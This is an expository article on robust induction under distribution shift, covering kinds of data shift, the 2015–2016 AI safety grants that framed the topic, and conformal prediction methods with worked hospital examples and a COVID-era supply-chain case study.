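# Robust induction under distribution change: detecting shift, explaining anomalies and minimising adversarial risk

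## Why induction fails when the data change

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. In machine learning, an algorithm fits a predictor to past cases, called the training data, and people then apply it to new cases. Nearly all the mathematical guarantees for this procedure assume that the old and new cases come from the same source. Robust induction is the study of what a learner can still do when that assumption fails. It covers detecting changes in the data, recognising and explaining cases that do not belong, limiting worst-case losses, finding failures before deployment, and declining to answer.

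The condition often fails. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, warns that a model can do very well on its test set and then fail badly in deployment when the data suddenly shift. In a well-known case, Ginsberg and colleagues published a method in 2009 for estimating flu incidence from search-engine queries. Over the years they measured, its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official US figures. By February 2013, according to lecture slides from the Fields Institute, the method was predicting double the incidence.

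### What a learner assumes

Let $x$ stand for an input, such as a medical scan, and $y$ for its label, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The source distribution $P$ gives the probability of each pair $(x, y)$ in the process that produced the training data. The target distribution $Q$ does the same for the cases that arrive in deployment. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss under one of these distributions:

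$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. Risk is always defined for a particular distribution, so a model's error rate is incomplete without a description of where the cases come from.

Take an invented hospital whose classifier errs on 5% of the scans from scanner A and on 30% of the scans from scanner B. In the training data 90% of scans come from A, so the source risk is

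$$0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 7.5\%.$$

In deployment 80% of scans come from B, and the target risk is

$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 25\%.$$

The classifier and its error rate on each machine are the same in both calculations. The overall error rate more than triples only because the mix of machines changes.

A bigger test set would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the hospital draws 10,000 test scans independently from the source. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, implies that the measured error will be within 2 percentage points of 7.5% with a probability above 99.9%. This is an accurate estimate of the error on the source, but not of the error after the data change. Measuring the error separately for each scanner would have helped, but only if somebody had recorded which scanner produced each scan and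 suspected that it mattered.

The predictor's own confidence may not help either. *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, uses the example of a car's image detector that recognises 80% of objects by day and 40% on a rainy night. These figures are also made up, but Ziebart's point is that the system keeps making strong predictions when its accuracy drops, because nothing in its training led it to weaken them.

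The usual way to state the learner's assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each case is drawn from the same distribution and no draw affects another. For many purposes the weaker property of exchangeability is enough. Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable.

The cards in a shuffled deck are exchangeable, because every order of the 52 cards is equally probable, but they are not independent. The chance that the second card is an ace is 1 in 13 before anyone looks at the first card, and 1 in 17 if the first card is an ace. Daily temperatures in a northern city from January to July are neither exchangeable nor independent. They rise, so the same temperatures in reverse order would be far less probable.

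Suppose a rule scores 99 old scans and one new one by how odd they look, treating all 100 alike. If the scans are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new scan has exactly a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest, because each scan is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. This is true whatever the distribution of the scans. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching reliable error rates to predictions, builds on this argument. But if the hospital uses scanner A until June and scanner B afterwards, the sequence of scans is not exchangeable, and the July scans may rank near the top more often than the argument predicts.

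### The ways in which data can change

The probability of a case splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. The two-scanner hospital is an example, provided that this probability has not changed for scans from either machine. The hospital can then correct its error estimate without new labels by weighting each source case by the density ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$. This ratio is $0.2/0.9 \approx 0.22$ for scans from A and $0.8/0.1 = 8$ for scans from B, which gives a weighted error of 25%. The correction fails if scans arrive from a scanner C that was absent from the training data, because $P(x)$ is zero for those scans and the ratio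 is undefined.

Label shift is a change in how often the labels occur, while the inputs that go with each label look the same. In a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but a flu patient has the same symptoms as in any other month. Label shift does change what an input implies about the label. Suppose a test comes out positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A positive result then means about an 8% chance of illness if 1% of patients are sick, and a 50% chance if 10% are. Label shift is fairly tractable because Bayes' rule gives the new chance once the new frequency of illness is known. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* that a model can adapt even when the label frequencies keep changing and the true labels are never revealed.

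Concept shift is worse because the relation between input and label itself changes, and old data no longer show the new relation. The cause may be in the world or in the labelling. Kellis, in *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, uses the record of diabetes diagnoses after 2009 to warn that automatically derived labels may change in meaning, so that the same patient gets a different label. Concept drift is a related and often broader term. Carta, in *Concept Drift Detection*, uses the term for any change in the real world that affects the distribution of inputs and outputs and disrupts a model's predictions, as the COVID-19 pandemic did to models of normal behaviour. Carta distinguishes drift from noise and outliers, which can occur even when the underlying process has not changed.

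Two other cases fit this scheme poorly. The first is the appearance of new classes, meaning labels with zero probability in the source distribution. A classifier whose only outputs are "healthy", "pneumonia" and "lung cancer" will give one of those three answers for a patient with tuberculosis. The second is change chosen by an adversary. A spammer studies a filter and rewords the message until it passes. In image recognition, pixel changes too slight for a person to notice can sharply raise the error rate. Unlike in the other cases, the target distribution here depends on the predictor, so retraining the spam filter prompts more rewording.

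The category of a shift, and therefore whether a correction for covariate shift is valid, can depend on which variables are recorded. Suppose a bright patch means a tumour 60% of the time on scanner A and 10% of the time on scanner B, where it is usually an artefact. Suppose also that such patches are equally common on both machines, and that scanner A's share of the scans falls from 90% in training to 20% in deployment. If the classifier receives the patch and the name of the scanner, this is covariate shift, and reweighting corrects for it. If it receives the patch alone, the chance that a patch means a tumour falls from $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 55\%$ to $0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 20\%$, which is concept shift, even though only the mix of scanners has changed.

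In practice, several changes tend to occur together. Kellis lists ways in which two American hospitals might differ, including biases of the machines, the age and health of the population, treatment patterns and socioeconomic factors. There may also be no single target distribution. In *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) study data that arrive in batches, each of which may have a new distribution.

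### Where "robust induction" came from

The grouping comes from AI safety work of 2015 and 2016. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, issued an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk committed 10 million dollars to it. FLI received about 300 applications requesting 100 million dollars in total and made 37 awards in July 2015, according to Krakovna's *AI Risk Why and How*. FLI's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gave the planned sum as about 7 million dollars, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the first round at 6.5 million. Three of the projects directly concern induction under change.

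Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University divided the history of AI into three stages. Early programs worked with "known knowns", such as chess, where the designer knows everything about the program's world. From the 1980s, researchers added "known unknowns", possibilities that a designer can list and assign probabilities. Dietterich wanted to work on "unknown unknowns", which the designer did not anticipate. For the hospital, the share of scans from B next year is a known unknown, and a scanner C that nobody has heard of is an unknown unknown. The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* describes his plan to feed scores from anomaly detectors into conformal prediction, so that a learner would behave safely when it encountered new classes or arbitrary changes in its inputs. He also wanted systems to monitor as many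 variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the task, as the scanner's name does in the bright patch example until the mix of scanners changes.

Ziebart, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, started from the observation that standard statistical models often become more confident in unfamiliar situations, whereas people become less so. He called the assumption of exchangeable or IID data "particularly brittle" for systems that act on their own in the physical world. He proposed instead to assume the worst new data consistent with what the learner has observed. A predictor that prepares for this worst case cannot be confident about matters on which its data provide no evidence.

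Percy Liang of Stanford complained that failures under changed conditions are often silent and hard to diagnose. Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* sets out his three remedies. The first was to train models that suit any target distribution within a stated "safe" family, instead of a single target. The second was to recover the process behind the labels, not merely the labels. The third was to test during operation whether the assumptions behind the first two still held, and to switch to a fallback when they did not.

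Richard Mallah of FLI surveyed the whole area for a conference on data, learning and inference in Italy from March 30 to April 1, 2016. CSER's *DALI 2016* lists his talk. His slides of April 2016 group three aims under robust induction: awareness of distribution change, anomaly explanation, and adversarial risk minimisation. These aims roughly match the grants, although both Dietterich and Liang planned to detect change.

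In their 2016 review of concrete problems in AI safety, Amodei and colleagues called for systems that perform reasonably when the distribution in deployment differs from the one in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda of the same year (Taylor, 2016) lists a related problem, "inductive ambiguity identification", first among its eight topics. Mallah explains in *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a January 2017 survey from the Future of Life Institute, that this means a system should detect cases whose classification is highly underdetermined by the training data and report them to people.

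Suppose every training photograph shows either a brown bear in a forest or a polar bear on ice. A rule based on fur colour and a rule based on background both fit all the photographs, but they would classify a brown bear on ice differently. One technique in Mallah's survey, "knows what it knows" learning, keeps every plausible rule and asks a human when their predictions differ.

Ambiguity of this kind differs from a change in distribution, since ambiguous cases can also occur, rarely, in the source itself. Agreement among the rules that the learner has kept is a safe sign only if the true rule is one of them. If all the rules make the same mistakes on scanner B, they will not disagree there, and the learner will not ask a human any questions despite the rise from 7.5% to 25%.

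### Why some assumption always remains

Every method needs some assumption about future data to predict well. Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarises Liang's position as saying that good predictions are possible without assuming where the test data come from. This is a fair slogan for dropping the IID assumption, but it cannot be literally true, and Liang's own proposal still makes an assumption through its "safe" family.

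David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past cases give no logical guarantee about future ones, and the same argument applies to classifiers. For any predictor $f$ that gives one definite answer per input, there is a possible target distribution $Q$ in which the true label always differs from that answer. The target risk of $f$ is then 100%, however good its past record. No amount of source data can rule out such a target, because the data are evidence only about the source distribution $P$. A method can therefore guarantee a lower risk only by excluding some targets in advance.

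The methods therefore differ in what they assume about future data. Basic conformal prediction assumes that future data are exchangeable with past data. Reweighting assumes that $P(y \mid x)$ does not change. Ziebart's approach assumes that the target is consistent with certain statistics of the observed data, and defences against adversarial inputs assume that alterations do not exceed a stated size. Unlabelled data from deployment are enough to check some of these assumptions. A hospital can count its scans from B in an afternoon, but it needs biopsies to find out whether a bright patch still means a tumour.

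Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, goes furthest in dropping the identical-distribution assumption. It considers every computer program that could generate the observations, gives a program of $k$ bits a prior weight of $2^{-k}$, and predicts with the weighted mixture of the programs that fit the data so far. The data need not be IID or exchangeable, because a program can describe a change in their source. For example, the program for "scanner A until June, then scanner B" is slightly longer than the one for "scanner A for ever". If the true process is computable, the total expected squared error over an infinite future is finite, with a bound proportional to the length of the shortest program for that process.

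This does not settle the practical problem. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and the weights depend on the choice of programming language. The theory also assumes that the world is computable. A more serious problem for a hospital is that the bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Before June, the record fits equally well with programs in which the hospital switches scanners in June, in August or never, so the mixture may be badly wrong just when the change happens. The mixture recovers by comparing each prediction with the true outcome. The theory assumes this outcome is available immediately, but a hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis or never receive one.

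## Conformal prediction before and after a change in distribution

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers. A hospital's software might report "pneumonia or healthy" instead of "pneumonia", with a guarantee that such sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the approach in the 1990s. It works with any predictor, because the guarantee requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A poor predictor produces larger sets, but they still contain the true label at the guaranteed rate. The guarantee no longer applies after a change in distribution, but several newer methods recover part of it by making a different assumption or collecting more information.

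### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some labelled cases from the training data as a calibration set. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a predictor to the training data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is large when the label $y$ fits badly with the predictor's output for the input $x$. For a classifier, one minus the probability it gives to $y$ will do.
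3. Compute the scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the $n$ calibration cases, using their true labels. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the error level and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input $x$, the prediction set contains every label $y$ whose score $s(x,y)$ is at most the threshold.

Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration scans and accepts an error level of 10%. Then $k = 0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Say this score is 0.85 and the largest is 0.95. For a new scan, the classifier gives 60% to "healthy", 30% to "pneumonia" and 10% to "lung cancer". The scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, so the prediction set contains "healthy" and "pneumonia" but not "lung cancer".

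There is an equivalent description in terms of conformal p-values. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of scores at least as large as its own, counting the new case itself:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s(x,y)\}}{n+1}$$

The prediction set contains the labels with $p(y) > \alpha$. Only one calibration score is at least 0.90, the score for "lung cancer", so that label's p-value is $2/20 = 10\%$. This is not above the error level, so the set excludes the label. Ranking inputs without labels in the same way gives a test for outliers.

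The proof of coverage uses the rank argument. Let $S_{20}$ be the score of the new scan with its true label, which the hospital does not need to know. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when $S_{20}$ is no larger than the 18th smallest of the other 19 scores. If there are no ties, this means that $S_{20}$ is among the 18 smallest of all 20. The predictor was not trained on any of these 20 scans, so if the scans are exchangeable, their scores are too. $S_{20}$ is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the coverage is $18/20 = 90\%$.

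In general, the coverage without ties is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise it. With fewer than nine calibration scans and a 10% error level, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite threshold is high enough and the prediction set must contain every label.

Setting scans aside leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction avoids this by refitting the predictor for every candidate label, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction* that this is infeasible when there are infinitely many possible labels.

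### Four kinds of coverage

The guarantee just proved is for marginal coverage, which is an average over the random draw of both the calibration set and the new case. A good average can hide a very bad result for a minority. If 95% of patients are healthy and the sets cover 94% of them, but only 14% of the patients with tumours, then marginal coverage is still

$$0.95 \times 94\% + 0.05 \times 14\% = 90\%.$$

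Class-conditional coverage requires 90% coverage within each true label. The hospital can achieve it by computing one threshold from the calibration scans of healthy patients and another from those of patients with tumours, then testing each candidate label against its own threshold. Each class needs enough calibration cases, which is hard to achieve with hundreds of classes. The guarantee still holds under label shift. If tumours become more common but look the same, new tumour scans are still exchangeable with old ones, so coverage stays at 90% for any mix of labels. Other kinds of shift can break class coverage, and in general nobody can restore it without labels from the target distribution.

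A patient would prefer input-conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage among people whose scans are exactly like theirs. No useful method can guarantee this for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Lei and Wasserman (2014). For a numerical label, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at every input that has zero probability on its own. Barber and colleagues later showed that no useful method can guarantee most of the relaxed versions they considered either.

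The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out strange behaviour in a tiny region. For any input $x_0$, there could be a second distribution that differs from the true one only very close to $x_0$, where its labels are a million times larger. If the region is small enough, a calibration set will almost never contain a case from it, so the two distributions produce practically the same data. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at $x_0$ under both must therefore include the huge label about 90% of the time, even when the data come from the true distribution. The same argument holds however large the labels are. It does not apply to inputs that recur, such as the name of a scanner, so a hospital can guarantee coverage for each scanner by calibrating each one separately.

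The last kind of coverage is coverage given the calibration data. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold on thousands of patients, so it wants to know the coverage for that threshold rather than the average over thresholds it might have had. If the cases are IID and the scores continuous, the coverage of a threshold set with 19 calibration scans follows a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. Its mean is 90%, but about one hospital in twelve would have coverage below 80%. With 999 calibration scans, the standard deviation is about 1 percentage point.

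### Reweighting when the inputs change

Now let the mix of scanners change. Suppose the prediction sets cover 94% of scans from scanner A and 54% of scans from scanner B. When A supplies 90% of the scans, marginal coverage is 90%. When A's share falls to 20%, it is

$$0.2 \times 94\% + 0.8 \times 54\% = 62\%.$$

Coverage also falls on real data. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) shifted the test inputs in nine public regression datasets along the direction in which they varied most, using 50 random splits of each dataset. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, but they often fell short even when the shift was small.

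Tibshirani and colleagues worked out how to correct for covariate shift. Their method gives each calibration case a weight equal to its density ratio, $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. For a new input $x$, the threshold becomes the smallest number $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i\,:\,S_i \le t} w(x_i) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)\right).$$

With equal weights this is the ordinary threshold. The proof adapts the rank argument. Imagine that someone sees all $n+1$ cases but not which of them is the new one. Because $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target, the probability of the arrangement in which case $i$ is new is proportional to

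$$Q(x_i,y_i)\prod_{j \ne i} P(x_j,y_j) = w(x_i)\prod_{j} P(x_j,y_j).$$

The last product is the same for every $i$, so the chance that case $i$ is the new one is proportional to its weight. In the ordinary proof, each case has a chance of $1/(n+1)$. Replacing these equal chances with the weighted ones again gives coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

The correction makes less use of the calibration data. Suppose the hospital has 100 calibration scans, 90 from A with a weight of about 0.22 each and 10 from B with a weight of 8 each. To see how much information is left, compare averages. If independent quantities have variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $\hat n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/\hat n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

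$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{(90 \times 0.222 + 10 \times 8)^2}{90 \times 0.222^2 + 10 \times 8^2} = \frac{100^2}{644.4} \approx 15.5$$

The ten scans from B carry 80% of the weight, so the 100 scans are equivalent to about 15.5 equally weighted ones. For a new scan from B at a 10% error level, the calibration scans with scores at or below the threshold must have a total weight of at least $0.9 \times 108 = 97.2$ out of 100. Omitting a single scan from B would leave at most 92, so the threshold cannot be lower than the largest of the ten B scores. At a 5% error level the required weight is 102.6, which exceeds the total weight of the calibration scans, so the prediction set must contain every label.

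Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. In each of 5,000 trials they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the unshifted test cases on average, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test cases to create covariate shift. With the true weights, coverage was 90.8%, though it varied more from trial to trial than without a shift. Coverage varied by about the same amount when they ran the ordinary method with only $\hat n$ calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

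In practice the hospital does not know the density ratio and has to estimate it. One way is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If this classifier gives an input the probability $\hat p(x)$ of coming from the target, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ estimates the ratio up to a constant, which cancels. The exact guarantee does not hold for estimated weights, but in the wing experiment they gave an average coverage of 91.0%, both with logistic regression and with random forests. That experiment was easy, however, because it had five input variables and a shift of exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes produced infinite weights until the researchers capped the probabilities.

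The density ratio is much easier to estimate when the cause of the change is recorded. Suppose only the mix of scanners has changed, while the images from each scanner and their relation to the labels have not. The density ratio for the image and scanner name together is then the scanner's new share of scans divided by its old share, so the hospital can count scans instead of modelling millions of pixels. Label shift, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats alongside covariate shift, allows a similar shortcut. The weights are then $Q(y)/P(y)$, and the user needs to know how common each label is in the target.

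Researchers have also adapted weighting to large language models, where prompts from a new subject can make ordinary prediction sets miss the correct answer too often. A 2025 method gives calibration questions more weight the closer they are to the new prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, its coverage was more reliable than that of ordinary conformal prediction, especially when the shift was large. However, the proof above does not apply to these weights without further assumptions, because they are based on closeness rather than a density ratio. Two questions may look alike and still differ in how often the model gets them wrong.

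Weighting can also make coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, simulated shifts in four public datasets and found that weighting made both unusually low and unusually high coverage more common. They proved an upper limit on the error rate that holds for most calibration sets. The limit exceeds $\alpha$ by an amount that grows quickly with the largest density ratio, $B$, but for a fixed $B$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of calibration cases.

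This limit can be too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the density ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everyone else. Under a bound scaled by $B$, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller than it is. But for the ratios to average to 1, the group must make up only about one source case in 2,000. By the formula for effective sample size, the weighting reduces the sample by less than a quarter. In the two-scanner hospital the large loss is real, because scanner B supplies most of the new cases.

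### How much coverage a change can cost

If the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, density ratios for inputs are not enough. Barber, Candès and colleagues instead asked how far coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. Their *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the user fixes in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight than old ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes out the guarantee as

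$$\Pr(\text{true label in set}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^{i}), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_{j} w_j}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is zero and the weights do not harm coverage.

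Suppose 90 of the hospital's 100 calibration scans date from before a change and 10 from after it. Let the distance be 0.2 for each old scan and zero for each recent one. With equal weights, the loss is at most $0.2 \times 90/101$, or about 18 percentage points. Giving the old scans a weight of 0.1 cuts this bound to 9 points, but reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 33. Excluding the old scans cuts the bound to zero, but leaves only ten scans for calibration.

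The bound covers every kind of shift, including concept shift. But calculating it requires the total variation distances, which are infeasible to estimate for distributions of images without strong assumptions. If the old and new scans never look alike, the distance is 1, and with equal weights the guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to about 1%. The actual loss of coverage may be much smaller, since a scan can look different and still get a similar nonconformity score.

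Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, report that they can estimate such losses in coverage, and reduce them, under arbitrary shifts using unlabelled data from the target. Their approach uses optimal transport, which measures the difference between two distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. But a hospital would see the same scans whether a bright patch meant a tumour 55% of the time or 20%, and coverage may be very different in the two cases. Without further assumptions, a bound from unlabelled scans has to allow for the worse of the two.

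### Adjusting the sets as labels arrive

A hospital that learns the true diagnosis after each prediction can correct its sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by changing the error level. Let $\alpha$ be the target and $\alpha_t$ the level in use for case $t$. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if the set for case $t$ misses the true label and 0 otherwise. The update is

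$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where the step size $\gamma$ is a small positive number. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, and the level settles only where one set in ten misses.

The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ drops below 0, the method includes every label, so the next set cannot miss and the level rises again. If $\alpha_t$ goes above 1, the set is empty, which is bound to be a miss, and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates gives

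$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

and since the left side is bounded, so is the sum. Dividing by $T\gamma$ yields

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For a starting level of 0.1 and the same step size, the right side is $181/T$. This limits the gap between the error rate and the target to about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases, and to 1 point after 18,100. The guarantee is therefore weak over short periods, although real performance is usually much better than this worst case.

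The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the sets are useful. A program that includes every label nine times out of ten and no label the tenth time has exactly the right long-run coverage for a 90% target, but its sets give a doctor no information. Coverage can also be too low for one stretch of cases and too high for another, even when the long-run average is right.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on daily share prices by predicting how much prices would move. They examined 12 stocks and presented results for four on which a fixed error level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage over two-year windows about as close to 90% as independent random misses would have. It did much worse when the score measured absolute errors instead of errors relative to the predicted volatility. The choice of score still matters because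 some scores change less than others when the market changes.

Their other test used vote totals from about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 presidential election. The researchers ordered the counties by time zone, because eastern states report earlier. With a fixed error level, coverage fell sharply whenever the reports moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method kept it near 90%.

More recent versions are designed to keep the sets small. *Score-Based Diffusion Priors for Adaptive Conformal Inference under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, 2026) builds nonconformity scores from a diffusion model, a generative model that learns the distribution of the data. On real data, the average set size was 6–39% smaller than with earlier adaptive methods, and coverage was within one percentage point of the target.

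All these corrections need labels that arrive quickly. If the two-scanner hospital's coverage drops to 62%, the error level falls at first by about $0.005 \times (0.38-0.10) = 0.0014$ per labelled scan. Lowering it from 10% to 5% then takes at least 36 confirmed diagnoses on average. If biopsies take three weeks, the hospital makes no correction during that time. A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the prediction sets swing between too large and too small, and the best value depends on how fast the distribution will change. Gibbs and Candès list delayed labels and the choice of step size among the open problems.

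### Preparing for every nearby distribution

Cauchois and colleagues offer protection in advance, with no labels from the target and no density ratio. The user states how far the target may be from the source, and the method finds a threshold that gives 90% coverage for every distribution within that distance. The distance can be any of a family of measures called f-divergences. One of them is the chi-squared divergence,

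$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big],$$

where $w$ is the ratio of the target probability of a case to its source probability.

For this divergence the worst case has a simple formula. Suppose a threshold gives coverage $\beta$ on the source, and the target is at a distance of at most $\rho$. Since $w$ averages to 1 under $P$, the change in coverage is the average of $w-1$ times the difference between the coverage indicator and $\beta$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits this change, so that target coverage is at least

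$$\beta-\sqrt{2\rho\,\beta(1-\beta)}.$$

To guarantee 90% coverage, the user chooses $\beta$ so that this expression equals 0.9. If the share of scans from B may rise from 10% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.056 and the required source coverage is 96.3%. If it may rise to 80%, the divergence is about 2.72 and the required coverage is 99.8%. Estimating such an extreme threshold with a full guarantee takes more than 560 calibration scans.

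Weighted conformal prediction can use smaller prediction sets for the same change because it uses knowledge of which scans will become more common. The robust threshold also has to allow for every other change of the same size, including changes in what the scans mean. Patients get the larger sets from the robust method even if the shift never happens. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) connects the robust method with prediction sets for inputs that an attacker has altered.

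The difficult part is choosing the radius $\rho$. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding sizeable groups of calibration cases on which coverage is worst, and making $\rho$ large enough to bring those groups up to 90%. One of their procedures tries many random directions in the space of inputs, and another uses regression to find a direction in which scores rise. They call their way of estimating plausible shifts well motivated "but still heuristic". It would detect scanner B if B's scans stood out in the calibration data, but it could not detect a scanner C with no scans in that data.

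### Eight prediction tasks during COVID-19

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows how unevenly a real change in distribution can affect coverage. Lee used a public dataset of supply-chain records with eight classification tasks, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. The models were trained on records from before February 2020. Lee used records from February to July 2020 for calibration and a first check, and later records for the final test. For each task, Lee trained 50 gradient-boosted classifiers with different random seeds. Gradient boosting adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The target coverage was 90%. Each task had at least 35,000 calibration records, so a small sample cannot explain the coverage failures.

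| Task | Number of labels | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Share of the most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54.2% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms (items) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
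| Delivery terms (orders) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 42.6% |

Coverage fell by more than 70 percentage points on three of the eight tasks and barely changed on one, although all eight cover the same period. Standard tests for a change in distribution raised an alarm on every task, but the strength of the alarms had a rank correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of coverage. A classifier separating old from new inputs scored above 99.9% on every task, so its score could not show which tasks had lost the most coverage.

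Lee proposes a warning sign that is available before deployment: the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. In two of the three worst tasks, the dominant feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of the values in the combined training and test data occurred in both. These models had learned to rely on an identifier that is nearly always new, a mistake a careful engineer could have spotted without conformal prediction. Timing also mattered, since the losses were 6 to 143 times smaller in a comparison that used only data from 2018 and 2019.

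The evidence for the warning sign is weaker than the correlation suggests. It comes from only eight tasks in one dataset, and the number of labels predicts the loss nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.74. Lee added eight outside datasets, which raised the warning sign's correlation to 0.85 and suggested that the number of labels was not the cause. But four of those eight had no real shift, so coverage would have held on them whatever the models relied on. The sign also works poorly for other kinds of model, with correlations of 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks.

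The study is more convincing when it shows that raising coverage can make prediction sets too large to use. Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 points for shipping conditions, 60 for payment terms and 72 for sales groups. For sales groups, however, the sets grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 labels. Such a set is valid, but a list of 340 or more possible sales groups is no practical help to a clerk. Lee judged the adapted sets usable only for shipping conditions, where they contained about 30% of the 45 labels. Retraining every quarter raised coverage for shipping conditions by 19 points, but this result came from a single random seed and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

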